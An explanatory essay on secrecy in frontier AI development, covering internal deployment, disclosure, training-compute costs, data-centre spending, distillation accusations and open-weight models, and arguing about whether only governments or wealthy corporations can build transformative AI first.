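# Secrecy in the development of transformative AI, and why governments or wealthy corporations are likely to be the only developers

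## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Many people who write about the risks of artificial intelligence expect a few national governments or very rich companies to develop the most powerful systems first, because hardly anyone else can pay for the computers. They also expect these developers to keep the systems secret at first, because such a system would be worth a great deal to whoever had it alone. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an essay by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, predicts that a system as good as the best humans at every cognitive task will by default be "a closely guarded secret for some months", and that only the developer's leaders, its security staff and a few teams will know what it can do. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view in *AI Behind Closed Doors* by looking at what companies stand to gain. They expect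 a growing number of advanced systems to stay inside the companies that build them, some for as long as they are in service.

### The argument in four steps

Laid out in full, the argument is a chain:

1. Frontier AI, the most capable AI of its day, costs so much that only states and very rich companies can build transformative AI first.
2. Those developers have strong reasons to hide what they have.
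3. Weapons programmes that governments ran under similar pressures kept the public out.
4. Public oversight of transformative AI will therefore come late or be weak.

The part of the argument about cost appears in *Build AI by the People, for the People*, an older Schneier on Security article in favour of government-funded models, which treats companies and governments as the bodies large enough to pay to train a large model. Most of the rest comes from the AI Futures Project, which predicts that the leaders of an AI project will fear a public backlash, faster competitors and a forced shutdown. It cites the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb, whose managers hid it from Congress partly to protect its funding. It concludes that a few dozen people would judge whether the new system was safe.

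Any one of these steps could be false even if the others are true. If a cheap new method let a university group build transformative AI first, the cost step would be false, but the group might still hide its work just as carefully. It might even find this easier, with few staff and no giant data centre. The step about motives is open to doubt because companies need to show customers, investors and recruits what they can do. Developers who want secrecy may also fail to achieve it. The AI Futures Project concedes that developers would struggle to conceal an AI that had to learn from millions of customer interactions, though it expects concealment to be feasible if such a system arrives within a few years.

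The historical step is evidence that organisations which want secrecy can keep very large projects secret, even from their fellow citizens, but it is not evidence that AI developers want secrecy. The analogy weakens with every difference between the cases, and a company that sells its models to the public is very different from a wartime army laboratory. If the analogy fails, the conclusion about oversight has to rest on what AI developers do now.

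The conclusion can be wrong even if every earlier step in the argument holds, because a legislature can require developers to disclose what they would rather keep secret. SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, already requires developers to assess the catastrophic risks of using their models internally and to submit quarterly summaries. But Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) write in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that the law does not specify which facts about that use developers must disclose or make public.

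### The terms

"Transformative AI" is a coinage of Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it roughly as AI that sets off a transition at least as large as the one that farming or industry once brought about. Since that leaves a lot to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed definition, under which AI qualifies if it meets any one of these conditions:

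- It can do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing some other technology that goes on to drive a transition of that size.
- It can perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or more than half of all wages.
- It is itself the main driver of the transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

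An AI would count as transformative if it could read the scientific literature, propose hypotheses and design experiments well enough to speed up technology as much as the Industrial Revolution did, even if it could do little else. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), by contrast, has to match people across the whole range of intellectual tasks, and superintelligence has to greatly exceed them in nearly all. Most arguments about secrecy concern AGI. Karnofsky thought AGI would probably be transformative too, but transformative AI need not be AGI. The difference matters because a state surveillance system could transform a society without ever having a public version. Software that makes office work somewhat faster would not come close to qualifying. Coefficient Giving's *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* stresses that the term implies an extremely large change, compared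 with looser talk of a "4th industrial revolution".

A frontier model is a model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but no longer is.

Compute is the computing work that goes into training or running a model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. In a training run, computers spend weeks or months setting a model's parameters by calculating over a large body of data. If 100,000 chips each performed 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at full speed for 100 days (about 8.6 million seconds), the training run would use 10⁵ × 10¹⁵ × 8.6 × 10⁶ operations, or roughly 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Real chips fall short of full speed, but the total still depends on how many there are, so a developer's budget for chips limits what it can train in a given time.

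Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them and the necessary hardware can run the model, so a thief who copied a company's weights would not need to train it. Some developers release open-weight models, such as those in Meta's Llama series, whose weights anyone may download.

Researchers use the phrase "internal deployment" in two ways. Stix and colleagues use it to mean making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization", and Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, adopt nearly the same wording. Charnock and colleagues object that this definition leaves out models that do sensitive work inside a company but are also available to the public. They count any model that a developer uses for tasks such as AI research, producing training data or maintaining core infrastructure.

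In the broader sense, which suits the question of secrecy better, internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside its own organisation, whether or not the public can use it. For example, Anthropic sells the programming tool Claude Code, and its own engineers can connect it to the company's private code. Kwon and Casper point out that the internal version of a system may lack the public version's safeguards and may have permissions that no customer gets, such as the ability to launch training runs. Outsiders who know a product well may therefore not know what it does inside the company.

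### Two readings of "only developers"

The claim that governments and wealthy corporations are the only developers of transformative AI can mean that nobody else can build it first, or that nobody else will ever be able to build it. The argument needs only the first, weaker claim. Its four steps are consistent with others catching up, since computing gets cheaper and methods spread, and a capability that only a government or wealthy corporation can afford today may be within reach of many others some years later.

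What secrecy can achieve depends on which reading is true. If others catch up, secrecy gives the developer sole possession for a period, and the relevant questions are how long that period lasts and what the developer does during it. If others never catch up, outsiders can never test the developer's statements by building a comparable system themselves.

If the weaker claim is true, the stronger one could become true as well. Stix and colleagues describe a "winner takes all" dynamic that could follow from automated AI research, the use of AI systems to build better AI systems. The developer furthest ahead has the best automated researchers and so pulls further ahead. If that effect is strong, the first developer comes close to being the only one, unless rivals can copy or rediscover its methods within months.

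Secrecy affects who can compete to develop transformative AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that if each developer must make every discovery in-house, a group's odds of winning rise more than proportionally with its size, unless the successful design turns out to be extremely simple. If developers share their research and winning takes only one more insight, the odds rise only in proportion to size, and a small group has a real chance. But sharing algorithms also makes computing power the main remaining difference between rivals, which helps the rich. Bostrom leaves the net effect open because it depends on whether hardware or software turns out to be the bottleneck. Developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio,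 Clare and colleagues, 2026).

### Who builds frontier models in late 2026

The leading developers are companies, not governments. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which each gave METR, an independent organisation that evaluates the capabilities and risks of AI models, access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The leading companies also have stronger models than those they have released. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article that drew on more than two dozen sources, reported that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. An Anthropic mathematician used one of them to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. The internal-public gap is the distance between a developer's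 best internal model and its best public one, in time or in measured capability.

### Four things a developer can hide

Bostrom describes openness as "a vector with multiple dimensions", meaning that a developer can be open about one matter and closed about another. For an AI project, the relevant matters are whether the project exists, what its system can do, how the developer built it, and how people make decisions about it.

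A project's existence is the most basic thing to keep secret, since nobody can ask about a project they have never heard of. The legal scholar David Pozen built a theory of government secrecy on this point in *Deep Secrecy* (2010). He calls a secret deep when outsiders do not know that officials are concealing anything, and shallow when they know that a secret exists but not what is in it. Citizens can demand the contents of a shallow secret or vote against the people who keep it, but they cannot demand the contents of a secret they do not know about. Depth comes in degrees, which Pozen measures by how many people know, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and when they find out. American "black" programmes, whose existence the government classifies, are at the deepest end.

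A well-known AI company can't hide to that extent. Everybody knows that OpenAI trains models, for example. But a particular model or training run at such a company can still be a deep secret. Pozen calls this the problem of specification. Hardly any secret is deep if it is described in general enough terms, so one has to specify the secret before judging how well it has been hidden.

A developer can admit that a model exists and still disclose little about what it can do. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covered an internal system under the name "Model 2". A commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes its description as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", another Anthropic model. That phrase alone doesn't show how much more capable Model 2 is. Disclosure can also come late. METR (2026) dates its observations on a later model, Claude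 Mythos 5.2, to September 23 and published them on November 9, so for almost seven weeks the testers had findings that the public did not.

Rivals most want to learn how a developer made its system, so companies guard that information. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let the evaluators see a large amount of internal evidence on how far AI was speeding up its research. It then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but without most of the evidence behind them. This drawback is hard to avoid because the same facts often reveal both what a system can do and how it was made. For example, Charnock and colleagues note that if a company disclosed how much of its computing power went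 to internal models, outsiders could better estimate what those models can do, but competitors might also learn of a new training run long before any release.

Decisions, the last of the four, include who may use an internal model, for what, and which warnings the leadership takes seriously. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose, among other things, which internal uses they prohibit and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. The same autumn, METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report with access to a private version and other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Someone who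 had read only the public version would have had difficulty raising that doubt.

The case for secrecy is stronger for some of the four than for others. Bostrom worried most about openness in science and source code, which could make the race between developers so close that none could pause for safety work without falling behind. He thought openness about capabilities helps society prepare but may also spur rivals on, and he generally welcomed openness about goals and governance. The AI Futures Project takes a similar position. It wants the public to know what the latest systems can do and to be able to criticise the people in charge of them, but it doesn't want terrorists to get the weights.

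It also matters who a developer keeps a secret from. The AI Futures Project expects the Chinese government to find out about a secret American project whether or not the American public does, much as Soviet spies learned of the Manhattan Project while Congress did not. Kwon and Casper focus on regulators, who cannot reliably find out for themselves which internal systems exist, what they can do or how companies use them. An outside evaluator under a confidentiality agreement may know all of that about one company but be free to publish only part of it.

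## What it costs to build a frontier model

The claim that only governments and wealthy corporations can be the first to build transformative AI depends on better models continuing to need more compute, and on that compute costing more than almost anyone else can pay. The non-profit research institute Epoch AI estimates in *Trends in AI*, last updated in November 2026, that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Training costs have grown more slowly, at about 3.5 times a year, because chips keep improving. Since 2023, the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has risen about 49% a year. To keep pace, a developer must still spend more than three times as much on its largest training run each year, unless it finds a better method.

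### Why better models need more compute

A scaling law is a regular relationship between the resources that go into a model and how well the model performs. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues described one for language models in 2020, and in 2022 Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues revised the advice on how to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more data. Both groups measured performance by the model's loss, which is a score for how badly it predicts the next piece of a text it has not seen. Each time a developer multiplies the compute by some factor, the part of the loss that training can remove shrinks by a fixed percentage. As a formula:

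L = E + k ÷ Cᵃ

Here L is the loss and C is the compute in FLOP. E is the loss that no amount of training removes, since nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers find the constants k and a by training many smaller models and fitting a curve to the results.

The exponent a is small, so returns diminish quickly. If a were 0.05, for example, ten times the compute would remove about 11% of the reducible loss, and another tenfold increase would remove 11% of what is left. Halving the reducible loss would take 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute. At constant chip prices, a developer that starts with a $1 million training run would pay $10 million for a run that cuts the reducible loss by 11%, $100 million for the next 11% cut, and $1 billion for the one after that.

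Loss is only a rough guide to what a model can do, though, and the largest run does not always produce the best product. For years each of OpenAI's GPT models was roughly a hundred times larger than the last, but GPT-5 broke the pattern. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue it. Its predecessor, GPT-4.5, was very large but disappointing. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

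According to Epoch AI, the final training run for GPT-5 used less compute than the one for GPT-4.5. OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development still rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, as the company spent more on working out what to train.

### From operations to dollars

Anyone who knows the size of a training run can estimate its price. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use a formula that works in two stages:

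chip-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600)

cost = chip-hours × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that the run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and each other. The 3,600 converts seconds to hours.

An illustrative training run uses 5×10²⁶ FLOP, on chips that can each perform 2×10¹⁵ operations a second and that average 40% utilisation. Each chip performs 2.88×10¹⁸ operations an hour, so the run takes about 174 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $350 million. To finish in 100 days, the developer needs about 72,000 chips running continuously.

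The cost estimate is sensitive to its assumptions. Denain and Wu allow for utilisation of 15% to 35% in the main stage of training and prices from $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At 20% utilisation, the illustrative run costs about $700 million. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from a score, has even lower utilisation because the model spends much of its time generating answers. A developer that shifts more training to this stage gets fewer operations for its money.

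xAI, now part of SpaceXAI, carried out a real training run of the same size for Grok 4. At about 5×10²⁶ FLOP, it is the largest run in Epoch AI's public records. Epoch AI separately estimated that the run took 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips and cost $490 million. The estimate relies largely on xAI's public statements, which are often vague, so the true cost could be much higher or lower.

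### How the forecast of billion-dollar runs has fared

In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (May 2024), Cottier, Rahman and colleagues estimated the cost of training 45 models, each among the ten most compute-intensive at its release. For each training run, they counted electricity and the share of the hardware's value that the run used up, starting from the purchase price and assuming that hardware loses a little over a quarter of its value each year as better chips appear. By this method, the cost of a frontier run had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016. As a check, they also priced the runs at historical cloud rental rates, which gave totals about twice as high but nearly the same growth, 2.6 times a year.

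"The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models" estimates that the most expensive run of 2017, for the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero, cost $600,000 and that GPT-4 cost $40 million. By the paper's own account, individual estimates are accurate only to within a factor of three or four. The growth rate, 2.4 times a year, is more certain. The paper uses it to forecast that the largest runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027, since four years of growth at that rate would raise $40 million to about $1.3 billion.

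The same team found that AI chips made up 44% of the cost of the final training run on average, the rest of the servers 29%, the network connecting them 17% and energy 9%. For four models, they also estimated the cost of the whole development, including experiments and salaries. R&D staff accounted for 29–49% of that total, if company shares count as pay, while hardware took 47–65% and energy 2–6%.

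All of these figures spread the price of the hardware over its useful life, but someone has to buy it first. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the hardware used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million to acquire, twenty times the cost of the training run. A newcomer has to raise the larger sum or rent hardware from someone who already owns it.

Two and a half years later, the forecast looks sound, though no public estimate confirms it. At a growth rate of 2.4 times a year from GPT-4, the largest run would have cost about $300 million by mid-2025, when Grok 4 came out at an estimated $490 million. If costs had then risen 3.5 times a year, Epoch AI's current estimate of the growth rate, the largest run of summer 2026 would have cost about $1.7 billion. But Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's cost data up to July 2026, and the most expensive known run still cost hundreds of millions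 of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4.

That gap may reflect what developers disclose more than what they spend, since a billion-dollar run could easily have taken place without appearing in anyone's database. When Epoch AI listed the largest models in 2025, it had to infer the compute of several from their test scores, and it gave no figure for others, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even the cost of a relatively well-studied run is uncertain. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips, 90 to 165 days and $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. Multiplying these together gives about $130 million at the low end and $1.2 billion at the high end.

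Some insiders expected billion-dollar training runs sooner. Cottier and colleagues cite Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said in April 2024 that developers would probably spend close to a billion dollars on a single run that year. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, apparently cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

### The rest of the bill

The final training run is a small part of what a frontier developer spends. Before it starts, the company tests ideas at various scales, produces synthetic data (training material that other models generate) and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu estimate that only 9.6% of OpenAI's $5 billion of R&D compute in 2024 went to the final runs of released models. They made the same comparison for two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they sold shares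 on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. MiniMax had spent $141 million on R&D compute over a year, about 22.6% of it on final runs. Z.ai had spent $216 million, 12.3% of it on final runs.

The sample is only three companies and the error bars are wide, but the pattern holds across firms of very different sizes in two countries. If the illustrative $350 million training run made up a tenth of its developer's spending on R&D compute, that spending would total $3.5 billion.

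Cottier and colleagues assumed a much smaller multiple, with total compute only 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run. They counted the work behind a single model, whereas Denain and Wu count everything a company spent on research compute, including work that may only benefit later models. The broader count is better for judging who can stay at the frontier, because a company that could afford only the final run would have to know beforehand which design would work. Companies further back can partly avoid this problem, and spend less than the leaders, by copying what the leaders have shown to work.

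Spending on salaries has grown along with spending on hardware. OpenAI credited 25 contributors on GPT-3 and 284 on GPT-4. Google named 941 on Gemini Ultra, though many of them probably spent very little time on it. Cottier and colleagues estimate median pay, including shares and overheads, at $330,000 a year, but warn that this may be far off for particular companies. They left out the cost of acquiring data and the cost of the buildings that house the hardware, so their totals are too low by an unknown amount.

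Electricity costs much less than the chips. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 used 310 gigawatt-hours, which would cost $25 million to $62 million at its assumed prices of 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. Getting that much electricity to one place is harder than paying for it, since even if spread over 100 days it requires a steady supply of about 130 megawatts.

A data centre costs far more than any single training run. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical site with one gigawatt of computing equipment costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. These figures come from Epoch AI's model of a hypothetical American site full of recent Nvidia servers. If the upfront cost is spread over the life of the equipment, the site costs about $8.5 billion a year. The annual cost is about $13 billion if the servers become obsolete after three years and $7 billion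 if they last seven.

### What the largest companies spend

Four American companies build much of this infrastructure. The table compares their capital spending in 2025 with their plans for 2026. The 2025 figures come from Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, and the 2026 plans come from the companies' October earnings reports, as collected in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

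| Company | 2025 | 2026 (planned) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $134.7 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $91.5 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $118 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | $72.2 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $416 billion | $720–740 billion |

The total has risen by about three quarters in a year, and Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely for 2027. This spending is straining even these companies' finances. Their combined free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in the twelve months to September 2026. According to an Epoch AI analysis reported by The Decoder, infrastructure spending by the four companies and Oracle is growing by about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow is growing by only 23%. Alphabet has raised $85 billion by selling shares so that it can keep building.

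The $700 billion in capital spending overstates what it costs to develop a frontier model. Amazon's total includes warehouses, for example, and its cloud division accounted for $51 billion of the $79 billion the company spent in the third quarter. Epoch AI has argued that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers. Those developers also use a large part of their compute to serve customers. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between R&D and running its products. The cost of a final training run, on the other hand, is an underestimate. A better measure is what a frontier developer spends on compute in a year, which is now tens of billions of dollars.

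Most of the money goes on chips. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5 times a year since 2024, compared with about sixfold in 2023. Training compute has been growing faster, at five times a year, so the largest runs are taking up a growing share of the available computing power or running for longer. Both the share and the length of runs have limits. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs, and notes that growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. If a developer trains a model for too long, a run started later, on newer chips and with better methods, can produce a better one.

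The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million H100 chips. In August 2024 the largest was a Google site with the capacity of 80,000, according to Epoch AI. The record has doubled about every seven months since then. Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028.

### What money cannot buy quickly

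Microsoft has the money for more chips but cannot get all the capacity it wants. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts in October 2026 that "we still have demand that exceeds supply" (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). That month, the company cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion because other firms were late delivering computing capacity. Earlier in the year, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) concluded that the industry was not buying enough compute to meet demand, despite record spending.

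AI chips depend on scarce components. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy, made up 63% of component costs, up from 52% at the start of 2024. Only a few firms make this memory, and new factories take years to build. Chip production is still rising quickly for buyers already in the queue. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the chips it makes with Google in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s in computing power and double the previous quarter's output.

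Newcomers have to compete with orders that the incumbents placed long ago. By the end of September 2026, Alphabet alone had committed to $924 billion in future purchases. Having a large domestic chip company has not yet solved the problem. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which runs on its own Ascend chips, has only about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

Building a data centre and supplying it with power also take time. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt site takes about two years to build. If the record for the largest site keeps doubling every seven months, it will grow about tenfold in that time, so a data centre ordered at today's record size may be fairly ordinary when it opens. The world's AI computing already draws tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?* reports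 concerns in both the United States and Europe that grids may not keep up. Developers can generate their own electricity, as xAI did when it ran its Memphis site largely on mobile gas turbines while training Grok 4. This probably makes a site more expensive, but it can avoid the wait for a grid connection.

The shortage of skilled researchers is harder to quantify. People learn to manage a training run on 100,000 chips mostly by working on such a run, and few employers have that many chips, so a new developer has to hire from its rivals. Those rivals can afford to pay their researchers well to stay. Anthropic earns about $14 million in revenue per employee and OpenAI about $6.5 million, more than any technology company in Forbes's ranking of 2,000 large public companies. Automated AI research might ease the shortage by letting a small team do the work of a large one, but the team would need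 even more chips to run its automated researchers.

Raising the money may be easier than spending it, at least for companies that already lead. Epoch AI studied Anthropic's expansion in August 2026 and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to further growth in frontier compute.

### Who meets the bar

Many organisations can pay for a model that would have been at the frontier a few years ago. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models from twelve developers that were trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, which is about half of what GPT-4 used. The developers included the Saudi state oil company Aramco and smaller firms such as Mistral in France. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would now cost about $7 million on the chips in the illustrative example.

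Far fewer developers are at the current frontier. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the total computing capacity that each of five leading developers was using at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving customers.

| Developer | Capacity in H100 equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
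| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

By a reasonable count, five developers meet the bar today. Amazon and Microsoft own enough hardware to join them if they gave more of it to their own model builders. The leading Chinese developers are harder to place. Epoch AI includes ByteDance among the companies with enough hardware for large-scale training, but China's six leading AI firms together earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Some of them still release strong open-weight models. No government meets the bar, though a few could afford to.

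Two of the five started out with very little money. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified in 2026 that the company expected to spend $50 billion on computing that year, up from $30 million in 2017, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Major AI Compute Spending and Infrastructure Race*. OpenAI began as a non-profit, and donations could not have covered that growth. Microsoft has invested more than $13 billion in it and holds roughly a quarter of the company, according to *The Money Machine*, a newsletter article. Under their arrangement, OpenAI for a long time received only 20% of the revenue when Microsoft sold OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud. Since a renegotiation in April 2026 it has received none, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

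Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, spent $433 million on compute in 2023. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, it spent nearly $10 billion. It rented the machines from Amazon and Google, which both also invested in it, and Amazon built a data centre complex in Indiana for it. Anthropic also planned to spend $50 billion on its own sites, which the newsletter ARPU described as an attempt to become its own landlord. But The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* suggests that it has kept renting on a far larger scale.

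A frontier developer can start without much money, but it has to persuade rich companies to back it. OpenAI and Anthropic did so when building a frontier model cost far less than it does now. A university group or new start-up would have to persuade backers to provide tens of billions of dollars a year, while competing against companies that already have customers.

Renting also limits what a developer can keep secret. OpenAI and Anthropic still own very little of the hardware they use, so their suppliers know roughly how much computing power they have. Several suppliers are also rivals. Google and SpaceXAI both sell computing capacity to Anthropic while building their own frontier models.

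## Cheaper routes to advanced AI and how far they widen the field

The cost of reaching a given level of AI capability falls quickly. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the example of a program that sorts images with 93% accuracy, which cost more than $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. If frontier models get cheaper in a similar way, the costs described in the previous section only delay other developers. Some may hardly have to wait, because they can copy, download or steal what the leaders have paid to develop. In early December 2026, the best model that anyone could download was about three months behind the best public one. A developer with such a short lead will struggle to keep the technology to itself.

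That is the best case against concentration. It depends on how far each cheaper route can take a developer without billions of dollars.

### Better algorithms and cheaper chips

Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a dollar could buy in AI chips doubled about every two years. Better algorithms meanwhile reduced the amount of computing a task required. From 2012 to 2022, researchers halved the compute for image recognition at a fixed accuracy about every nine months. Pilz and colleagues combine the two trends into what they call compute efficiency:

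p = fₐ(fₕ(i))

A developer invests an amount of money, i, in training compute. The function fₕ converts the money into operations, and fₐ converts the operations into performance, p. When either function improves, reaching a given performance costs less, so more developers can do it. This is the access effect. A developer with a fixed budget also gets higher performance, which is the performance effect, and the richest developers benefit from it too.

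Suppose a company can spend $1 billion on a training run, a smaller firm $100 million and a university group $10 million. A new method then makes every dollar ten times as effective. The table applies the scaling law from the previous section with an exponent of 0.05. It shows only the part of the loss that training can remove, with the company's starting value set at 1.00, and lower values are better.

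| Developer | Budget | What the same result would have cost before | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | $1 billion | $10 billion | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Smaller firm | $100 million | $1 billion | 1.12 | 1.00 |
| University group | $10 million | $100 million | 1.26 | 1.12 |

If some dangerous skill appears at a loss of 1.00, only the company has it at first. With the new method, the smaller firm gets it too, but by then the company is at 0.89 and may have found another skill. A second tenfold gain would bring the first skill to the university group, but the company would then be at 0.79 and the developers' ranking would be unchanged.

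At the two historical rates above, a tenfold gain takes a little under two years. The company's budget would probably also grow in that time. If it grew 3.5-fold a year, like the cost of frontier training runs, it would increase almost tenfold. The company would then reach 0.79 while the smaller firm reached only 1.00, widening the gap between them from 0.12 to 0.21.

Smaller developers catch up when performance can barely improve any further. Programs could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, so a richer developer had almost nothing left to gain. Pilz and colleagues expect smaller developers to catch up wherever extra accuracy stops being useful. It is hard to see where that point would lie for scientific research. In direct contests such as financial trading, even a tiny advantage can be worth a lot.

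Some valuable systems are also cheap to train. Pilz and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold, a protein-structure program, took about 10²⁰ FLOP, which would cost around $70 at the prices in the previous section's example. Transformative AI need not be general, so a specialised system trained with that much compute could in principle qualify. But Google DeepMind, which built AlphaFold, is part of one of the world's richest companies, and the final training run was presumably a tiny part of the project's cost.

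Secrecy weakens the access effect, because others benefit from a better algorithm only if they learn of it. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues conclude that algorithmic advances now spread mainly through employees changing jobs, leaks and independent discovery.

### Distillation

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model a very large number of questions, collects the answers and, where possible, the reasoning behind them, and trains its own model to produce similar text. The developer needs access to the stronger model, money for the queries and enough chips to train the student, but avoids much of the cost of finding out how to produce such answers.

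In a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, accused six Chinese companies of doing this on a huge scale: Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot AI, StepFun and Z.ai. According to the agencies, the companies have extracted billions of tokens (words or fragments of words) from American models since at least late 2024, partly through a grey market of resellers that hides users' identities. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' model development, and they call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

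China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless. A ministry spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers borrowing from China in another way, by building products on top of Chinese open models.

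Sources disagree about how much of China's progress distillation explains. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) drew on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, which show increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

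The dates favour the second view in at least one case. The advisory alleges that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 became available around June 9, 2026, and Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16, according to the investor Tunguz. Five weeks is long enough to refine a model but very short for training a large one from scratch, though the advisory says Moonshot had also distilled older models. Some of the advisory's own dates are puzzling. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025.

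Distillation works only on a model that outsiders can query, so if a developer keeps its best system for internal use, competitors can distil only the weaker models it sells. The agencies also advise American companies to look for suspicious patterns of use and subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers, which would make the answers less useful as training data.

### Open-weight models and how far behind they are

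Open-weight release is the cheapest route for the recipient, because someone else has paid for the training. Running the largest models still takes a lot of hardware. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which at one byte each fill 2.8 terabytes, the memory of 35 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes apiece. At $2 per chip-hour, renting those chips costs $70 an hour, which a university or small business can afford. Smaller models lag further behind the frontier but need much less hardware. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a finding from August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier models within a year of their release.

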